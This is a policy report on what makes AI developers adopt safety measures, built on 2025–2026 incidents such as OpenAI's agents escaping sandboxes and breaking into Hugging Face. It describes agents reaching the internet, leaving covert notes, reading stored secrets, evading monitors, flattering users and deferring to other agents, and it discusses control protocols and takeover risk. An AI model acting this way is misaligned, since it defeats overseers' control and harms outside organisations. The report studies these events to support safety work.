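# What Suddenly Raises an AI Developer's Willingness to Adopt Safety Measures

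## What willingness means inside an AI company and what can raise it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each company decides how much to spend on keeping its models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse by customers or through the models' own unintended behaviour. Some of that money goes to research on unsolved problems. But engineers already know how to carry out other safety measures, such as reviewing what a model does while it works, testing it before colleagues use it, and letting outsiders inspect it. Companies often know about such measures for a long time without adopting them, and then adopt several within weeks.

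Willingness is how much money, computing power, delay and inconvenience a company's leaders will accept for safety at a given time. Writers on AI safety also call it political will or buy-in. When it rises, leaders can approve a measure in August that they refused in spring, even though the measure is no better or cheaper. A trigger is an event that raises willingness within days or months, and a window is the period after a trigger in which leaders may approve what they refused before. The seven types of trigger are public incidents, alarming internal test results, legal deadlines, customer demands, staff pressure, changes of leadership and moves by rivals.

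The gap between known and adopted safety measures is wide. SaferAI, a non-profit that grades companies' risk management, gave its highest overall mark, 35%, to Anthropic in ratings that predate the summer of 2026. A company that combined every good practice already in use at one developer or another would have scored 59%, so even the top scorer could have gained 24 points by copying other developers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, once thought that dealing with the danger of AI systems working against their developers would take deep new insights. He now thinks that about forty fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he expects companies to find the time or appetite for far fewer measures than he once expected. Other researchers doubt that known practices would be enough, especially for systems much more capable than people.

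### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards, and it describes the company's procedure in some detail. Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. If it has, staff write a further report on the safeguards they plan. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones. OpenAI's executives approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

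The advisory group therefore has no power to impose anything. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a shorter public statement of the policy, also says that the company's leadership makes the final decisions. The group is also instructed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so a preference for less disruptive measures shapes its proposals before any executive sees them.

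A company's written procedures do not reliably show what it does in practice. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the answer matters because an advisory group can weigh only the evidence that someone has had time to gather. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still lists the advisory group and the board committee. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear how many are.

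A lot of safety work doesn't need approval from executives or the board. Research leads control training runs, staff time and shares of computing power, and they can start or block a small measure without asking the board. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company where a few worried employees can mostly do what they want as long as they don't bother anyone. A measure that takes few resources may need only the consent of the team it affects. If a measure would slow a major training run or a product launch, executives decide.

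### What a measure costs

Computing power is the easiest burden to quantify. To monitor a model, a company typically runs a second model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning, and both need the same scarce chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Shlegeris guessed that a small group of concerned insiders might control 3% of their company's computing power. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought 0.3% was more realistic, though he added that even that was enough for useful safety work. If a 20% overhead applied to any large part of a company's work, no such group could supply the computing power from its own share.

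Delay often costs more. A company that holds back a finished model for two months loses two months of sales and lets competitors catch up. OpenAI conceded in November 2026 that its new requirements slow its releases. The admission is credible because it is commercially awkward, although it also supports the company's claim to be careful.

Of the burdens a safety measure imposes, outsiders most easily overlook the extra work for colleagues. Shlegeris argues that a company will roll back a safety technique that makes someone else's job harder, so a team with little political capital should handle the complicated parts itself. Shah's main objection was that almost any useful measure affects other people's workflows. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting people, and production systems are more complicated than the proposal assumes. He made a partial exception for monitoring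 that reviews internal use after the fact, because it doesn't delay anyone's work. Another commenter pointed out that some safety measures also improve the product, for instance by catching failures that customers would otherwise encounter, and this benefit partly offsets the burden.

### How much willingness there might be

Shlegeris distinguishes four regimes of buy-in. In the safety case regime, a developer holds itself to a standard under which the overall risk would be minimal if every developer did the same. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. His standard is a less than 1% chance that the company's AI systems escape its control in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. He doubts that companies will meet this standard when they face competition.

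A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but lacks the time to apply safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at applying safeguards and unwilling to try hard. Under the existential war regime, the developer faces an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as losing control to AI, so it accepts risks that would be absurd in peacetime.

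These regimes describe how much risk a company tolerates, which can't be determined from its paperwork. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, but a company can write safety cases and still accept far more than a 1% chance of escape.

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, has described a related scale that covers governments as well as companies. Under Plan A, there is enough will for a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a deliberate slowdown. Under Plan B, the United States government treats a longer lead for American developers as a national security priority, which allows more time for safety work. Under Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to give up much of its lead over competitors to work on safety. Under Plan D, which is close to the present situation, the leading company gives the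 danger little weight, and perhaps ten people inside it try to put safeguards in place.

Greenblatt tentatively estimated the chance that AI systems take control from humans at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, using somewhat different definitions, and thinks that only a near-ideal version of the plan would do much better. These figures are one author's judgments, not based on a count of past cases, and the revision from 7% to 19% shows how tentative they are. It is easier to accept that Plan A carries less risk than to accept the size of the difference, since more time and effort should reduce the risk at least somewhat. Most of the change from Plan D to Plan A is also beyond what any one company can achieve. An event that transforms opinion inside a single developer could move it from Plan D towards Plan C, but Plan A requires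 an international agreement, which needs governments.

### Seven kinds of measure

Measures differ in which costs they impose, so an event that wins approval for one kind may do nothing for another.

Disclosure means telling outsiders something the company could have kept private. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits it to publishing its test results for major releases. Access limits restrict who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use. A developer might, for instance, offer a model's full hacking skills only to security firms it has vetted. Monitoring means that people or automated systems review what a model does, and its written reasoning where available, and can raise an alert or stop the work. By November 2026 OpenAI said it monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses software tools.

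Training changes alter what a model learns from, what it is rewarded for, or the conditions under which it learns. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which removes both a source of realistic practice and a way for the models to reach the outside world. Delay means pausing training or postponing a release, as OpenAI did when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

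Outside review lets people who do not work for the company check its models or safeguards. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI has promised to admit independent assessors during training, internal use and public release, for reviews that may last weeks or months. Their work is to include checking safety cases, testing critical safeguards and investigating serious incidents. Staff protections make it safer for employees to object. Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, and a developer could also promise not to stop departing staff from criticising it.

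The boundaries are not sharp. If a company agrees not to start a training run until an outside assessor has finished, it has accepted both outside review and delay, and the delay will probably be harder to get approved.

### A rule for when a measure passes

The following rule is this report's own device, and all the numbers in it are invented. A company adopts a measure when

p × L + S > C + D

Here p is the leaders' estimate of the chance of harm if they go without the measure, and L is what the company would lose if that harm occurred. S is the penalty for going without the measure whether or not harm follows, such as fines, lost sales or resignations. C is the measure's direct cost, and D is the cost of falling behind rivals because of it. The left side is the most the leaders would pay, so it roughly measures their willingness in money.

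| Situation | p | L | S | C | D | p × L + S | C + D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trigger | 2% | 500 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | Refused |
| After a public incident | 10% | 600 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | Adopted |
| Legal penalty on this company alone | 2% | 500 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 50 | Refused |
| Same penalty, rivals bound as well | 2% | 500 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 25 | Adopted |

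In the incident case, the higher estimate of risk is not quite enough by itself, because with p at 10% and L still at 500, the two sides are equal at 50. The measure passes because L also rises to 600. That rise may reflect regulators and customers being less ready to forgive a repeat. The fine is the same in both legal cases. The law in the last row succeeds because it lowers the competitive cost from 30 to 5.

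Under the same rule, low-cost measures need no trigger. A measure that costs 5 and doesn't affect the company's position against its rivals passes at the starting values, 10 against 5. A long postponement with a competitive cost of 100 fails even after the incident, 60 against 100.

The rule assumes that a measure removes the whole risk; if it removed only half, p × L would count for half as much. L also includes only the company's own loss. A disaster can cause outsiders losses far greater than the company could ever pay, and the excess enters the calculation only to the extent that the company's leaders care about it. Boards are unlikely to do this calculation explicitly, and p in particular is a guess about events that have few precedents.

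### Which term each trigger moves

A public incident is a harmful or alarming event that involves the company's own models or another developer's and becomes publicly known. It raises p because leaders have seen that such an event can happen, and it usually raises L because a second failure under public scrutiny would do more damage. The most prominent recent case is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

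An alarming internal test result raises p before anyone outside the company has suffered harm. If a safety framework attaches duties to the result, the result also raises S, because the company would have to break a published promise to carry on as before. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's safety framework, and therefore required stronger safeguards. The framework's 2025 text was stricter on paper, requiring OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

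Legal deadlines are dates from which a law or regulator requires a measure. They raise S because a company that misses them can be fined, and they lower D when competitors must meet the same requirement. Customer demands are conditions that buyers attach to a purchase. They raise S because a company that refused them would lose sales.

Staff pressure includes petitions, internal protest, public criticism and resignations. It raises S when the people threatening to leave are hard to replace. Employees can also move p by bringing their leaders new evidence, and one route may be much stronger than the other. Greenblatt, an outsider to Anthropic, doubts in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that pressure from ordinary employees there has much influence on high-stakes decisions, but he thinks empirical evidence could change the leaders' views.

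A change of leadership can alter several terms overnight, even if the facts stay the same, because the rule uses the leaders' own estimates. A new chief executive may think harm more likely than the last one did, or may count damage to outsiders as a loss worth avoiding for its own sake. Willingness can also fall if the people who took the risk most seriously leave.

Rivals' moves mainly affect D. When a competitor adopts a measure, following costs less, and when a competitor releases a powerful model without safeguards, restraint costs more. A fall in D doesn't change the left side of the rule, but it raises willingness in practice, because the sum leaders were already willing to pay now covers more weeks of delay. In the opposite case, where another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements,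 provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

### Judging whether a trigger caused a measure

A safety measure can follow an event without being caused by it. Timing is the first thing to check, because a change within weeks of an incident is more likely to be a response to it than a change a year later. But a very fast change may have been prepared before the incident. Engineers can rarely design, build and test a complicated monitoring system in two weeks, so a company that switches one on that fast probably had most of it ready.

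The company's stated reason is weaker evidence, because firms like to present changes that a regulator or a large customer forced on them as prudence. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards date from the Hugging Face incident. That explanation is somewhat more believable because it refers to the company's own failure, but it also makes the company look quick to learn, and it needs to be checked against dates, costs and independent reports.

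Internal documents are better evidence, when a court case, investigation or leak makes them public. Minutes, budget requests and messages can show what leaders thought before the event and what they turned down. Without them, an outsider often cannot tell whether leaders had refused a measure or nobody had proposed it.

A company's earlier public plans can also partly explain a safety change that follows an incident. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, a month after the break-in. It had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and Astra was approaching that level. Some revision was therefore due even without the break-in, though the break-in may have influenced its timing and contents.

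The hardest complication is that several triggers can occur at about the same time. Constantin links the rewrite to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results, which came within weeks of each other. The evidence supports a joint effect, but without a developer that faced only one of these events for comparison, there is no sound way to tell how much each contributed.

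## The case that public incidents move companies most

Before a failure, the people who control an AI company's budget weigh a cost they can calculate against a harm nobody has seen. Afterwards, they can read the record of what their own models did. A public incident also puts executives under time pressure, because customers, journalists and regulators want to know what the company has changed, and it embarrasses them, because they must explain why a known safeguard wasn't in place. An internal warning can also make a risk concrete, but without the public deadline or embarrassment.

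OpenAI's record from May to November 2026 is the best evidence for this view. Its models got out of their training and test environments before and after the company's public embarrassment in July, and it reacted very differently to the later escapes than to the earlier ones.

### The warnings nobody outside saw

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training exercises involved agents, models that work through long tasks using software tools. OpenAI had cut many of these agents off from the internet and meant them to work alone. Some still reached the internet and left notes for one another in an internal service that distributed software. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, that an internal team had noticed both behaviours in late May.

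A security tool raised another alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords and keys, closed one of the agents' routes, and rebuilt the service by 8 July. Tests of the models' hacking skills resumed, and agents soon got out again.

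On 11 and 12 July, agents taking one of those tests broke into Hugging Face to look for help with it. Axios reported that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

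The private failure in early July led to four days of repairs, while the public one led to months of changes. The contrast suggests publicity matters, but the later failure was also far worse, since it harmed another company. It also isn't clear that OpenAI's leaders had refused any safety measures before July. The company says the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or grasp what it meant. If so, poor communication was as much an obstacle as unwillingness. A public break-in makes poor communication less of a problem, because executives will hear about it anyway.

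### What OpenAI changed in July and August

In its first statement on the break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

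OpenAI announced the larger changes on 18 August, 28 days after its first statement, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and still was on 26 August, when OpenAI published its fuller account of the break-in. The company also required stronger isolation for any job that ran model-written code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

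OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered the hacking tests in July. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, if those models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

The system's detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. Other AI systems then review anything suspicious by reading the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone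 met the targets.

OpenAI says the overhead of about 20% applies only to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that is being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated this as devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company has not said what share of its computing it monitors. If monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's inference compute, for example, the overhead would be 6% of the total. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

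The delays probably cost more than the extra computing. On 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for secure environments. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported. Outside experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. That is small for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. OpenAI has not given a figure for the lost research time, though it has described the cost as great.

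The agents' break-in at Hugging Face persuaded OpenAI to pay for wider use of monitoring, a measure it already had. Before the break-in, the company monitored many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

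### The failure of 20 September

In September, another agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering during training and got online. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and when its search tool returned unrelated results, it used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. It received answers, including that the capital of France is Paris, but never identified the author.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, a news agency report from 24 October, dates this failure to 2 September. OpenAI's own post of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives the date as 20 September, as does Business Standard's September coverage, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The IANS report probably omits the zero in "20" by mistake.

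OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It later said the pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. But in the report quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. Exame (2026) dates the updated report to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days.

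Even six days is a striking response to a few questions sent to a chatbot. In May and June, agents had reached the internet and left messages for one another, and the work had continued. When the same company later faced a similar failure with less visible harm, it stopped nearly everything. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two failures, so the comparison supports the view that incidents raise willingness to adopt safety measures. It's also better evidence than the contrast within July, because here the harsher response followed the milder failure.

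OpenAI had also concluded in August that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking ability, and Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena about the break-in. OpenAI had also begun writing safety cases for its training runs. The one for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once the agent had reached the internet, continuing the run would have meant ignoring the company's own safety case. So the July incident may have influenced the September response partly through the procedures it led to, whether or not anyone felt alarmed at the time.

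### Training without the internet

When an OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, it was already working with a stored copy of the web, so OpenAI had moved at least some of its training offline before that failure. On 23 October, 33 days later, the company announced that it was training its frontier models without live internet access. The announcement seemed to be a response to the escape, and news reports presented the policy as new. The date of the move offline isn't public, so the 33 days measure only how long OpenAI took to announce the policy.

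Critics had been asking for something like it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who complained in September that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. He thought the commenters misunderstood the work, because thousands of researchers build and change training environments that need many different tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

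OpenAI found a cheaper version of the measure. Its agents browse saved web pages and use simulated applications, while the data centres keep the connections they need to operate. Exame notes that the infrastructure is not physically disconnected. In terms of the previous section's rule, the incidents may have raised the cost OpenAI would accept, but its engineers also lowered C, the direct cost of the measure.

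During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking agents attack its research systems. Business Standard reported in October that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging and checking users' identities. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but has not said which safeguards would be enough.

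The September failure also exposed a problem with stopping a run. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, and they were unsure whether the run should have ended. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began. On 18 November, 59 days after the failure, OpenAI described a system called Control Room. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Frontier research models are also cut off if Control Room becomes unavailable.

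The 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, so they would have saved little time in September if staff had still spent two hours deciding whether to give it. OpenAI separately promised to pause work automatically whenever a model reaches the internet, which deals with that delay more directly. Neither idea was entirely new in November, since the company had named fully automatic shutdowns as a long-term goal in August. The public timetable doesn't show how much of the work engineers had finished before 20 September.

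### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during evaluations, some of which dated back to April. On 31 August, it said that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers. These measures mostly delayed work, and the clearest burden was on staff time.

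A rival's incident seems to have been enough to make Anthropic search its records, and the pauses followed once it had found breaches by its own models. Even then, Anthropic was less willing than OpenAI to stop. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held.

One possible reason is that Anthropic had more control over how its incidents became public. Hugging Face had announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so OpenAI had little choice about disclosing its part. OpenAI's agents had also taken administrator control of some of the company's own research systems. The two companies' incidents therefore differed in severity as well as publicity, and two companies are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

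InfoCom reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement. This could be a delayed response to the summer's breaches, but government pressure may also explain part of the decision. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including American government websites, and IANS reports that this prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

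Meta also said in the weeks after the July attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Engadget lists Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving models. These accounts show that the problem was not confined to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they include no dated safeguard, and no burden from adopting one, to compare with the incidents. Disclosure is itself one of the seven kinds of measure, but it takes fairly little computing power and causes fairly little delay. The evidence from Meta and Google therefore doesn't do much to confirm or weaken the case.

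### When the harm falls on users

AI companies have also reacted quickly to failures in their consumer products, usually with measures that require smaller sacrifices. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and people soon posted many examples on social media. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which meant giving up one update. It later said that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and users' reactions in trials looked good. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, which could be a bigger sacrifice than the rollback if it led to real delays.

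On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Within a week the company announced a schedule for parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could link their accounts to their children's, restrict some features and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress. The controls took engineering work and may have made the product less attractive to some teenagers, but they did not require OpenAI to withdraw a model or stop training one. The trigger was partly legal, since the public learned of the death through a lawsuit.

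In early January 2026 there was an international outcry over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Users were asking it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January, roughly a week after the outcry began, X restricted the feature on its network to paying subscribers. That may have cost the company nothing, because it gave users a reason to subscribe. A firmer block on putting real people into revealing clothing followed on 14 January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, so the second restriction can't be credited to public anger alone.

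| Event | Days to the measure | Measure and its kind | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | 3 | Return to the earlier version (training changes) | One lost update |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | 34 | Parental controls (access limits, some monitoring) | Engineering work, possibly some use by teenagers |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | About 7, then about 12 | Paid access, then a block on some edits (access limits) | Little at first, then some lost use |
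| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed 21 July 2026 | 28 | Two-week training pause, isolation, wider monitoring (delay, training changes, monitoring) | Research delays and about 20% of the inference compute monitored |
| Anthropic's break-ins, disclosed 30 July 2026 | 32 | Halted evaluations, paused training environments (delay) | Several weeks of some work, about 150 engineers moved |
| OpenAI's training failure, 20 September 2026 | 0 to 5 | Pause of its most capable models (delay) | 6 to 11 days of training and evaluation |

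The count of days starts when an incident became public, where that is the relevant event, and ends when a company acted or announced what it had done. The July figures are upper limits because OpenAI and Anthropic had taken some of the steps before announcing them. OpenAI had its first controls in place by 21 July.

In these cases, how fast a company responds depends on whether it has to build something new, and has little to do with cost. A rollback takes days because the old model still exists, and a pause can begin at once because it only requires people to stop. Parental controls and new monitoring take weeks to build.

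### Repairs for the last failure

If an incident moves a company by making one danger vivid, we would expect the company to adopt measures against that danger and neglect others. Most of OpenAI's changes fit this pattern closely.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Agents exploited a shared internal service in July | Stronger isolation and fewer shared services |
| Monitors did not cover the hacking tests | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluations for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
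| Staff saw early signs but did not stop the work | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run |
| Agents kept trying to solve tasks that seemed impossible | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| An agent found a gap in network filtering in September | Two independent blocks, either of which would have closed the gap |
| A run did not stop automatically | Automatic pauses and a fast central stop |

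OpenAI also changed its training in response to what happened in July. Its investigators found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board that month. The company responded with training meant to make agents give up safely. It also began building exercises to teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents, because one had dropped its objections after another told it to go ahead.

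Fixing one weakness can leave others open. Despite the stronger isolation announced in August, an agent got online in September by a different route. Earlier in 2026, a pilot review by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

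But some of OpenAI's measures went well beyond the last failure. The company held back its largest training run to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, a much wider question than whether they could break into another company. It also attacked its own systems to look for weaknesses nobody had yet seen. On 29 September, during the pause, it published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They include storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. Guidelines are easy to publish, however, and OpenAI called the safety cases in them an "aspirational north star".

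So incidents mainly lead companies to fix the failure that just occurred, though they also lead to some wider measures. Those wider measures are the hardest to attribute to the break-in, because OpenAI was responding to Astra's growing abilities at the same time.

### When companies accept a high cost

The cases also fit the claim that an incident leads to costly measures only when it involves the company's own operations. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work after their models attacked outsiders during tests. The consumer scandals led to a rollback and limits on particular features, even though one involved a death.

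The rule in the previous section suggests a reason. A break-in at a company's own research systems exposes its secrets, some of which competitors or criminals want, which adds to L, the company's loss. Harm to a user affects L only through lawsuits, lost customers, regulation or the leaders' own concern. Leaders who care mainly about the company's losses would therefore pay more to prevent the break-in, even if they thought the harm to users was morally worse.

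A simpler explanation, though, is that some failures are easy to fix. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, but it had no comparable option for agents that could defeat its security. The ease of the rollback doesn't show that OpenAI would have refused a harder fix. The Raine case is a better test because more demanding options were conceivable, such as keeping minors out of long personal conversations. OpenAI chose parental controls first, and only about a year later added ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17.

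Half a dozen cases, chosen because they became famous, also don't justify the word "only". A company may have made an expensive change after a consumer scandal that attracted less attention. The cases support the narrower claim that leaders have accepted lost training time when an incident showed that their company couldn't control its own research systems, but have not made a comparable sacrifice in response to the best-known harms to users.

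### The companies' own word

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and their explanations don't always agree. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's post that day listed the break-in first of two developments that had made the work more urgent. By November OpenAI was saying that its stronger safeguards dated from the break-in.

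The August explanation could suit OpenAI as well as the November one, because a company facing investigations may not want to describe new safeguards as repairs to an old fault. The dates are more useful than either explanation. The first restrictions on research jobs came in July, before OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. If the two-week training pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, also before that decision. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools came after the decision, and OpenAI attributes the requirement to it. The break-in is therefore a more likely cause of the early measures than OpenAI's remark to reporters suggests. The dates don't prove this, since researchers may have seen worrying signs in Astra before the formal decision.

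Outsiders have checked some of the facts. The security company CrowdStrike reviewed OpenAI's findings about the July attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could contradict a false account. The repairs have had less scrutiny. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this when they reported in October.

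OpenAI's evidence that its monitoring works is mixed. When the company replayed the July incident with the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a weak test because OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the same incident. The September failure was a fairer test. The alert arrived within the promised 15 minutes, but staff took about five times longer to stop the run than the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August for serious alerts. OpenAI reported this itself, and the admission is credible because it makes the company look bad.

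The burden that safety measures place on a company is the hardest part to check. Outsiders can see that OpenAI has postponed a model, and customers would notice a higher bill, but outsiders can't see how much computing power the monitors use, how many research jobs had to wait, or how many of those jobs would have fallen behind schedule anyway.

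## The case that alarming test results can move companies before harm

If public incidents were the only thing that made companies more willing to adopt safety measures, someone would have to be harmed before each round of improvements. The first safety frameworks were meant to avoid this. They proposed that a company should decide, while a danger was still hypothetical, what it would do if a test showed that the danger had arrived. Its leaders would then have to carry out an earlier decision, which is easier than making a new one under commercial pressure.

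METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve.

### If-then commitments

The best-known statement of the idea is Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky joined Anthropic a few months later. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. In one of his examples, a company that found its model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get the instructions from it.

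The promise is easier to sign because it is conditional. People inside a company disagree about whether and when AI will become dangerous, and those who doubt the danger don't want to take precautions now. But they can accept a promise that requires little unless the danger appears, because they expect it never will. If they are wrong, the company has already agreed on what to do.

### From a test score to a decision

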